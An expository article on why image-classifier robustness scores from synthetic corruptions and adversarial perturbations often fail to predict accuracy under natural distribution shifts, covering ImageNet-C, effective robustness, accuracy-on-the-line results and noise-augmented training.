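# Why classifier robustness measured on synthetic noise and resolution changes may not transfer to deployment conditions

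## Classifiers, robustness scores and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "toucan", "teapot" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by adjusting the weights until its outputs mostly match the labels on a large collection of images, the training set. They then run it on a test set of labelled images that they didn't use in training. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong.

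The test set matters only as a stand-in. What a user wants to know is the error rate on future images, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, spell out the assumption that links the two. Suppose that images x with correct labels y come from some distribution D. The quantity of interest is the probability that the classifier f errs on a fresh draw from D, and the test error on a set S of draws estimates it:

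$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]$$

With 10,000 test images, the estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point (a 95% interval). This precision applies only to future images that also come from D.

Robustness is accuracy under changed inputs. A classifier that labels 76% of sharp photographs correctly but only 30% of noisy ones is fairly accurate but not very robust to noise. Photographing thousands of objects in bad light or through fog is expensive, so researchers usually use software to add random noise to existing photographs, blur them or reduce their resolution. These changes are also exactly repeatable. The evidence is mixed on whether the resulting scores predict accuracy when the noise comes from a real sensor and the low resolution from a distant camera.

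### Kinds of shift

The developer of a phone app that names houseplants might collect photographs from early users, train a classifier on most of them and set aside a random tenth for testing. Those test photographs are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same source and were collected in the same way as the training data. Illustrations scanned from an old botany book would be out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given in testing or use.

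If the developer runs a blur filter over her test photographs, she creates a synthetic shift, because an algorithm has altered existing images. Unmodified snapshots from a gardening club abroad would give her a natural shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, based on whether anyone modified the images to test robustness. Deployment conditions are the properties of the images the app receives in use, which may include pictures of leaves at dusk, pictures with a thumb over half the lens, and pictures that a messaging service has compressed twice.

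*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets that come closer to deployment conditions than most. It treats data as a mixture of domains, such as individual hospitals or cameras. In some tasks, the test domains are absent from the training data. For example, a tumour detector is tested on tissue slides from new hospitals, and a wildlife classifier is tested on photographs from new camera traps (cameras that animals trigger). In other tasks, the domains stay the same but their proportions change, so a group that is rare in training may be common in use. Standard training gave substantially lower accuracy out of distribution than in distribution on every dataset, but Koh and colleagues had selected the datasets for this gap. They left out candidates whose shifts did little harm to accuracy, including a set of driving scenes from different locations.

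A natural shift does not guarantee a realistic test either. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs, but its makers kept only those that a particular network had misclassified, and cameras in deployment don't select pictures that way. Researchers also disagree about how to classify some datasets. Taori and colleagues count ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of a standard test set, as a natural shift, while *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats it as in-distribution. The same study classes a set of black-and-white sketches as algorithmically synthesised, but *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a paper on adapting classifiers during use, lists sketches among natural shifts. A claim about whether robustness carries over to "natural shifts" therefore depends partly on which datasets the claimant includes.

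### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Most of the argument about synthetic robustness refers to one benchmark. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled web photographs, and its usual version has 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took its validation images, which serve in practice as a test set, and applied 15 corruptions to them. A corruption is a degradation that nobody designed to fool the classifier. Theirs fall into four groups:

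- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression

Each of the 15 test corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of every image. Most resemble flaws seen in photographs. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and pixelation occurs when software enlarges a low-resolution image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions because a network fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They supplied four extra types for tuning.

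To summarise 75 error rates in one number they use the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the reference model. The mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

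Both are usually written as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better. Here is the calculation for two corruptions and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers have long used for comparison. Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's average errors and ResNet-50's rounded corruption errors. Multiplying them gives ResNet-50's own error rates.

| Corruption | AlexNet, average error | ResNet-50, average error | ResNet-50, corruption error |
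|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | about 70.9% | 70.9 / 88.6 = 80% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | about 32.2% | 32.2 / 56.5 = 57% |

Over these two alone the mean corruption error would be (80 + 57) / 2 = 68.5%. Over all fifteen it is 76.7%.

The division keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also changes how much an improvement on each corruption counts. One fewer mistake per hundred images lowers the corruption error by about 1.8 points for brightness and by only 1.1 for Gaussian noise, because AlexNet did worse on noise. This difference is unrelated to how often a given camera produces noisy or over-bright pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by their approximate real-world frequency, but the benchmark counts all 15 types equally, which doesn't suit a harbour camera that spends half the year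 in fog.

Better classifiers make fewer mistakes on all images, including corrupted ones, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative version of their score, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. By that measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. It makes fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet does, but corruption raises its error rate by about as much. The same concern led later researchers to measure effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts.

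ImageNet-C remains in use. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large vision model trained without human labels, reports results on ImageNet-C alongside ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and other sets of unaltered images. *WISE-ATTA* uses only the highest corruption severity, a common choice in work on adaptation, so the ImageNet-C results in two papers can come from rather different tests.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out of distribution for models trained on images gathered in bulk from the web, because such collections already contain blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They searched LAION, one of these collections, and easily found images that resemble ImageNet-C's. In a statistical comparison of image features, ImageNet-C was at a distance of about 40 from LAION, compared with about 70 for six new distortions they designed,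 such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Strong models all score near the top on ImageNet-C, but their scores differ more on the new set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish whether a modern model's high ImageNet-C score comes from a general ability or from exposure to similar images in training.

However, the new distortions had to be highly artificial so that the web would not already contain them, and a photograph rebuilt from tiles is less like a camera image than a blurred photograph is. If the images in deployment will be blurred, a classifier's familiarity with blur is not a defect for predicting its accuracy there. Whether a test is OOD is separate from whether it resembles deployment, and in this case making the test more OOD made it less like deployment.

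### Adversarial perturbations

Corruptions take no account of the classifier under test. An adversarial perturbation does: it is a small change to an input, chosen to make that classifier err. To keep the change small, researchers bound its size with an $\ell_p$ norm. If δ is the list of changes to the individual pixel values, the condition is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \leq \epsilon$$

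For p = 2, this is Euclidean length. For p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value, so a bound of ε = 4/255 lets each colour value change by at most 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacker searches within this bound for the change that most increases the classifier's loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. The bound is part of the threat model, the assumed set of changes an attacker can make.

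Adversarial training builds the attack into the training process. At each step the developer first searches for a damaging perturbation of the current images and then adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss on the perturbed versions:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, w)$$

The resulting score measures worst-case performance within a small region around each image, while ImageNet-C measures average performance over much larger changes. A good result on one is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a good result on the other.

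### Three meanings of "does not transfer"

When researchers write that robustness does not transfer, they may mean that the score falls, that the ranking of models changes, or that the gain from an intervention (any change to a model or its training that is meant to raise robustness) disappears. The table below uses invented accuracies to show how these differ. Classifier A, classifier B, and a version of B trained with noise added to its images are all tested on corrupted images. The last three columns show alternative outcomes in deployment.

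| Classifier | Corrupted test images | In use: scores fall | In use: ranking changes | In use: gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 75% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| B with noise training | 78% | 63% | 73% | 70% |

When scores fall, every classifier loses 15 points, but the noise-trained version of B is still the best choice and noise training still adds 8 points. When the ranking changes, the average score is slightly higher than on the benchmark and noise training still adds 8 points to B, but A is now the best of the three, so anyone who relied on the benchmark chose the wrong classifier. When the gain disappears, A and B score exactly as they did on the benchmark, but noise training no longer improves B.

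A fall in score alone does not show that a benchmark is useless for choosing between models. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, so both sets contained ordinary photographs. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of classifiers, but their ranking hardly changed. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and ranked 64th both times. PNASNet, the top model on the old images, came third on the new ones, but it and the new leader both scored 72.2% to the nearest tenth. A buyer who trusted the old ranking would therefore have given up almost no accuracy on the new images, but would have badly underestimated the number of mistakes by relying on the old score.

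Model rankings sometimes reverse from one distribution shift to another. Liu and colleagues compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 35.4% to 40.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. It cut accuracy from 17.9% to 9.1% on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Neither dataset is a software-altered copy of ImageNet, so these reversals are not limited to comparisons between synthetic and natural images.

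Taori and colleagues mainly described vanishing gains. In their tests of 204 ImageNet models, interventions effective against synthetic changes gave little or no consistent improvement on natural ones. A gain can also vanish when a developer retrains a model for a new task. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) started with networks trained to withstand the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These networks were trained further on clean images from a harder dataset, then tested on clean images and on four corruption types absent from the earlier training. A ResNet-18 that had the initial robustness training scored 20.1%, against 20.6% for one that hadn't. Of the two other architectures tested, one also scored slightly below its baseline and the other scored less than a point above.

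All three meanings concern averages over many images, but a synthetic test can also be informative about individual images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, ran 44 classifiers on software-corrupted images and on photographs of the same images taken from a screen or a print. For each classifier, they took the images it labelled correctly when clean and ranked them by how well its confidence in the right answer held up under the synthetic corruptions. Under mild capture conditions, the lowest-ranked fifth contained 67% of the failures on screen recaptures and 45% of those on print recaptures. When the images were ranked by confidence on the clean image alone, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%. The improvement is moderate, and the method requires a clean original of each image, so it can be used in laboratory tests but not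 on pictures from a camera trap in a forest.

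## How transfer from synthetic to natural shifts is measured

When researchers test many classifiers on both synthetically corrupted and naturally shifted images, the same ones will probably do well on both. This is weak evidence that robustness transfers, because in-distribution (ID) accuracy is a confounder. Classifiers with higher ID accuracy make fewer mistakes on both kinds of images, so the two scores rise together even if resistance to noise doesn't help on natural shifts.

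Gu and colleagues tested classifiers on YouTube videos and found that the stability of predictions across neighbouring frames had a correlation of about 0.95 with accuracy on images with altered brightness, hue or saturation. When Taori and colleagues controlled for in-distribution accuracy, similar correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.5. Some of that difference may come from the videos, because human annotators had checked the frames in the later study. But the videos don't easily explain the results of one model, which was trained on images with altered saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1% under saturation changes, compared with 12% for a baseline model, but on video it fell by 18%, compared with 19% for the baseline.

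### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues' remedy is to compare each model with ordinary models of the same ID accuracy. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy one would expect of an ordinary model that scores x on the standard set. Effective robustness is the difference between actual and expected accuracy:

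$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

To find β, they plot the two accuracies of standard models only, meaning models that saw nothing but the usual ImageNet training set and had no robustness intervention. They then fit a straight line, after putting both accuracies on the logit scale:

$$\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$$

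The logit scale stretches differences in accuracy near 0% and 100%. An increase from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and on this scale it is almost four times as large as an increase from 50% to 55%.

Suppose the fit has slope w = 1 and intercept b = −0.5 (invented values). A model with 80% ID accuracy has a logit of 1.386. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.886, which corresponds to an expected accuracy of 70.8%. If the model scores 75% on the shifted images, its effective robustness is about +4 points. A second model with 90% ID accuracy has an expected accuracy of 84.5%. If it scores 76%, its effective robustness is about −8.5 points, even though it is one point more accurate than the first model on the shifted images.

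That last fact matters if the first model is a version of the second, altered to make it more robust. The alteration raised ρ by almost 13 points and made the model slightly worse at the job. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, relative robustness, for a model f′ that someone has made from f by an intervention:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Here τ is −1 point. A useful intervention needs both ρ and τ to be positive, and many real ones don't meet that condition. On one set of video frames, where a model's score depends on the worst frame in each neighbourhood, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5. Their accuracy fell less between frames than their ID accuracy would suggest, but adversarial training had lowered it so much that the ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the hardest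 frames.

### The 2020 correlations

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted the baselines on 78 standard models. Another 86 used robustness interventions, such as adversarial training or altered training images. The synthetic conditions included 38 types of corruption and several $\ell_p$ attacks. The natural conditions included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and still frames from two video collections, and the researchers later added ImageNet-R.

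They then left out the standard models and tested whether the remaining models that resisted synthetic changes also had high effective robustness on natural shifts. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to $\ell_p$ attacks |
|---|---|---|
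| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Still frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Still frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Taori and colleagues put only the ImageNetV2 row in their main text. Squaring its correlation of 0.24 gives about 0.06, so robustness to corruptions accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For the first set of video frames, it accounts for about 37%. Taori and colleagues call the video correlations significant but not very strong and leave the reason open.

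Models also show hardly any effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which makes it an odd place to look for transfer. The standard models lie so close to the fitted line that r² rounds to 1.00, and most other models are within one percentage point of it. Sampling error is also about one point, although much of it cancels when all models are tested on the same images. A weak correlation under these conditions is good evidence that corruption training doesn't help much on ImageNetV2, but it is weaker evidence about shifts where models with equal ID accuracy differ a lot in shifted accuracy.

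An average over many corruptions may also hide a few that predict well, as Taori and colleagues note. Effective robustness to brightness changes correlated at 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and at 0.48 with that on ObjectNet when the researchers saved the brightened images as JPEG files. Without that step, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.11. Much of the predictive value therefore depended on the JPEG step. Picking the best of several dozen corruptions after seeing the results also exaggerates how well it will predict the next shift. Even if a corruption predicts robustness well, training on it may not improve robustness much. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 for its baseline.

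Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5. Quantity alone can't explain these gains, because a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from an internal Google collection scored −0.23, while a different network trained on the same collection by another method reached 1.1. Even that network only reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

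### ImageNet-R and DeepAugment

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed an early version of these results. They relied mainly on ImageNet-R, the set of 30,000 paintings and other renditions covering 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave such pictures out, so classifiers trained on ImageNet are trained on few of them. Nobody altered the pictures to test robustness, so this is a natural shift by Taori and colleagues' own definition.

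The same paper introduces DeepAugment, which makes distorted training images. It passes each clean image through a network that outputs images, such as one for compression or for raising resolution, and damages the network in the process, for instance by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output shows the same object with unusual distortions. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on both these images and the clean ones, and in some runs added AugMix, an earlier method that chains simple operations such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colour levels. Neither method uses the ImageNet-C corruptions.

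| Training of ResNet-50 | Error, ordinary photographs of the 200 classes | Error, ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

DeepAugment with AugMix has a relative robustness of 10.7 points (63.9 − 53.2), with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table but also the most errors on ImageNet-R, so the gap by itself is a bad measure of robustness.

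Taori and colleagues tested DeepAugment themselves and confirmed the gain. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, about 17 points above an ordinary ResNet-50 at 41.6%, and its effective robustness on the renditions in ImageNet-R was 10.2 points. The benefit almost disappeared on newly collected photographs. The DeepAugment and AugMix network had an effective robustness of −0.08 points on ImageNetV2, against −0.77 for the ordinary network, and DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ObjectNet either. Among models with interventions other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-R at 0.76, compared with 0.35 among all the non-standard models.

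Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the gain to networks relying less on texture. Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on surface texture, which is different in a cartoon or an embroidery. Training on images with scrambled textures pushes networks towards other cues, such as shape. If that is right, the gain should disappear under shifts that leave texture unchanged, and results on two more of their datasets suggest that it does.

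StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of shopfronts sorted by type of business. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures from the United States, Mexico and Canada misclassified 27.2% of new pictures from those countries and 56.7% of pictures from France, where the buildings look different. DeepAugment raised the French error rate to 59.1%, and AugMix lowered it only slightly, to 55.4%. DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes. The standard network's score (higher is better) fell from 77.6 in distribution to an average of 55.1 under the shifts. The best method on this dataset, pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, raised both scores by 3.2 points, to 80.8 and 58.3, so the gap between them stayed at 22.5.

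The two groups therefore disagree less about the results than about how to describe them. Hendrycks and colleagues correctly present ImageNet-R as evidence against the hypothesis that interventions cannot help on natural shifts. But Taori and colleagues' published claim is weaker, that interventions give little or no *consistent* improvement, and the results on shopfronts and clothes support it. Hendrycks and colleagues overstate their own results when they call their gains on ImageNet-R, and on a small set of real blurry photographs, a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Their other conclusion, that no method they tested helped on every shift, is safer.

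### When accuracy under a shift follows a line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models have a predictable accuracy under the shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They used the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale, and used R² to measure how well a straight line fits, with 1 being a perfect fit.

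| Training data | Shifted test set | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera traps | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 |
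| CIFAR-10 | The same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

When the linear fit is good, larger networks, longer training and more data of the same kind all move a model along the line. When the fit is poor, ρ is not very informative. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. With a line fitted to such scattered results, half the models would fall above it and count as effectively robust just because of the scatter. Wrong labels in the data can also break the linear trend.

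Fog and Gaussian noise are both synthetic, so the division between synthetic and natural shifts doesn't explain why one follows a line and the other doesn't. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that might. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each image x is a list of d numbers from a Gaussian distribution with centre yμ and the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the classifier's accuracy is

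$$\mathrm{acc}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

Now let the shift move the centre from μ to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change the spread from σ to cσ. Substituting these into the formula and applying the probit Φ⁻¹ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{b}{c\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

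The first term is a straight line with slope a/c, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between θ and Δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the typical size of θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is about 0.02. A classifier therefore ends up close to the line however it was trained, provided its training gave no information about Δ. This condition may fail if the classifier was pretrained on other data, or if an attacker picks Δ after seeing the classifier.

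Gaussian noise breaks another assumption because it has the same absolute size in every direction, while real images vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose one classifier relies on a strong feature, with the classes centred at +2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another relies on a faint feature, with centres at +0.2 and −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are 97.7% accurate. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 96.3% and the second's to 65.3%. ID accuracy does not reveal this difference because it depends only on the ratio of distance to standard deviation, which is the same for both classifiers.

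Miller and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the usual noise with noise that has the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images. The R² of the linear fit rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They call this a possible explanation for some departures from the line, not a general theory, and they found that corruptions follow a line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10's small images. Still, the result suggests why a noise score may poorly predict accuracy under a natural shift. The score partly measures how much a classifier relies on faint features, which may remain intact in a new set of ordinary photographs.

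In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) sorted shifts by spatial frequency and found a result compatible with this. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. The shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set, is mostly low-frequency, as are changes of brightness and contrast, while Gaussian noise is high-frequency. In their experiments on networks with some weights removed, accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 followed the line closely, but accuracy under pixelation, Gaussian noise and impulse noise did not. With some ways of removing weights, models with better ID accuracy even did worse on noise. None of the model properties they examined, including ID accuracy, explained accuracy under every shift.

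### Models with different training data

Pretraining complicates the baseline. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further (fine-tuned) on CIFAR-10 or satellite images stayed on the usual line, but higher up, while on camera-trap pictures they followed a different line. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured pretrained networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined, while accuracy on both the standard and the shifted images kept improving. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but the same network kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks without pretraining never had much. Two teams could therefore start from the same pretrained network and report different values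 of ρ because they stopped fine-tuning at different times.

This problem is worse for CLIP and similar models, which learn from images with captions. They can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the labelled set, by choosing which of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a teapot", best matches the image. Early evaluations found exceptional effective robustness using ImageNet as the ID test set, but ImageNet isn't in-distribution for a model that wasn't trained on it.

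Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of ID test set can change which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models when the ID test was ImageNet, but the order reversed when the test set was drawn from YFCC. This happened because each group scored lower on ID images from the other group's data, which lowered the accuracy that the line predicted for it on the shifted set.

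Their solution is to use one ID test set for each source of training data. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the expected accuracy under the shift becomes

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

where expit is the inverse of the logit. The line has become a plane. To fit it, Shi and colleagues trained models on each source and on mixtures of the two. For ImageNet and LAION models tested on ImageNet-R, R² went from 0.216 with one ID set to 0.982 with two. Averaged over four natural shifts, the effective robustness of their LAION-trained CLIP models dropped from 5.96 points to zero.

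This weakens the one exception that Taori and colleagues had found. Measured against ImageNet alone, their models trained on Instagram pictures showed a gain of about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2. Shi and colleagues' LAION models showed a similar gain of 1.4 points, which disappeared when a second ID set was added. The Instagram gain may be the same artefact, but checking this would require a test set drawn from the Instagram data, which are private. There is stronger reason for doubt on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues found that Instagram pretraining cut one large network's error there from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram is full of drawings and other renditions, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a shift for that network.

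A CLIP model can still have an advantage on drawings. The two-set measure deliberately discounts gains from a model's training data to isolate what the training method adds, but someone who has to sort drawings is better served by the model that makes fewer mistakes on them, wherever its accuracy comes from. Publicly available CLIP models trained on LAION still had 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R under the new measure, down from 39.8 under the old one. The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on and having labels for LAION and YFCC images, which Shi and colleagues generated by matching captions to class names.

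### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Research on the robustness of vision-language models, many of which answer questions about images in writing, has stayed close to the older synthetic tests. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) describes existing studies as largely continuing the tradition of image corruptions and adversarial changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for instance, covers a wide range of visual distortions at varying severities. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that general-purpose corruptions miss the problems that arise in particular fields, and it introduces a set of corruptions for each field.

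According to *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), these models withstand many common corruptions fairly well, presumably because such effects are common in their training data. Researchers can measure a corruption's effect on the model's internal representation of the image or on its written answer, and in this study's experiments the internal effects did not carry over well to the answers. The study connects this with a more general finding that visual information reaches the answers poorly. If a model's answers hardly change when noise is added to the image, the model may be robust, or its answers may not depend much on the image.

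The 2020 finding therefore holds for the models it covered, nearly all of them ImageNet classifiers, but it is unsettled whether it holds for vision-language models. Settling this requires testing whether gains on corrupted images come with gains on natural ones, so high scores on corruptions are not enough. The paired photographs of Wei and colleagues (2026) don't settle it either, because they concern which images a given classifier will get wrong, not which interventions carry over to natural images. There is reason to expect different correlations from those of 2020, since the strong models that Li and colleagues tested all scored near the top on ImageNet-C, leaving little variation in those scores to correlate with other results.

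Computing ρ for these models is also difficult, because outsiders have no proper ID test set when the developer keeps the training data private. Relative robustness doesn't have this problem. Someone who fine-tunes a vision-language model on corrupted images can test it on corrupted and natural images before and after, without knowing what data the original developer used. They would also need to report the change in accuracy on clean images, since τ rises when a model gets better at everything.

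## Training with added noise

The most direct way to make a classifier robust to noise is to train it on noisy images. This is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training images so that the network learns from more variety than the original photographs contain. For images whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), training with Gaussian noise works like this:

1. Take a training image x and its label y, such as "toucan".
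2. For each pixel value, draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Add the numbers to the image and clip anything below 0 or above 1. With σ = 0.1, a value of 0.62 might become 0.75, and a value of 0.95 might become 1.07, which the software cuts to 1.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the noisy image, keeping the label "toucan".

The software draws new noise each time an image comes up. Written as a formula, the developer minimises the average loss over both images and noise:

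$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),\, y;\, w\big)$$

Adversarial training uses almost the same formula, but takes the worst δ within a bound instead of averaging over random δ. Randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial perturbations, also relies on networks trained with Gaussian noise. Real sensor noise is less regular than this Gaussian noise because its strength depends on the brightness of each part of the scene.

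Training with added noise clearly makes a classifier more robust to that noise, but it is harder to establish how far the benefit extends to other corruptions.

### Specialists and left-out distortions

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared networks with people on a simplified version of ImageNet with 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, including low contrast, blur, rotation and two types of noise. Uniform noise adds to each pixel a number drawn evenly from a fixed interval, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

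Each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. The training sometimes slightly improved performance on other distortions and sometimes made it worse. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on eight distortions each, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight of their training distortions, so a single network has enough capacity to handle them together. On the noise type left out of its training, each network scored only 11 to 14%. A specialist network trained on that noise scored above 70%, and guessing would give 6.25%.

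These were harsh tests. The uniform noise, for example, was added to images that had already been turned grey and reduced to 30% contrast. But Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern with the ordinary ImageNet-C corruptions and all 1,000 classes, which they reported in an appendix to their 2020 study. They trained ResNet-50s on one or several corruptions, picking a corruption and a severity at random for each image. Robustness sometimes carried over to other corruptions, but each network was mostly robust only to those it had trained on.

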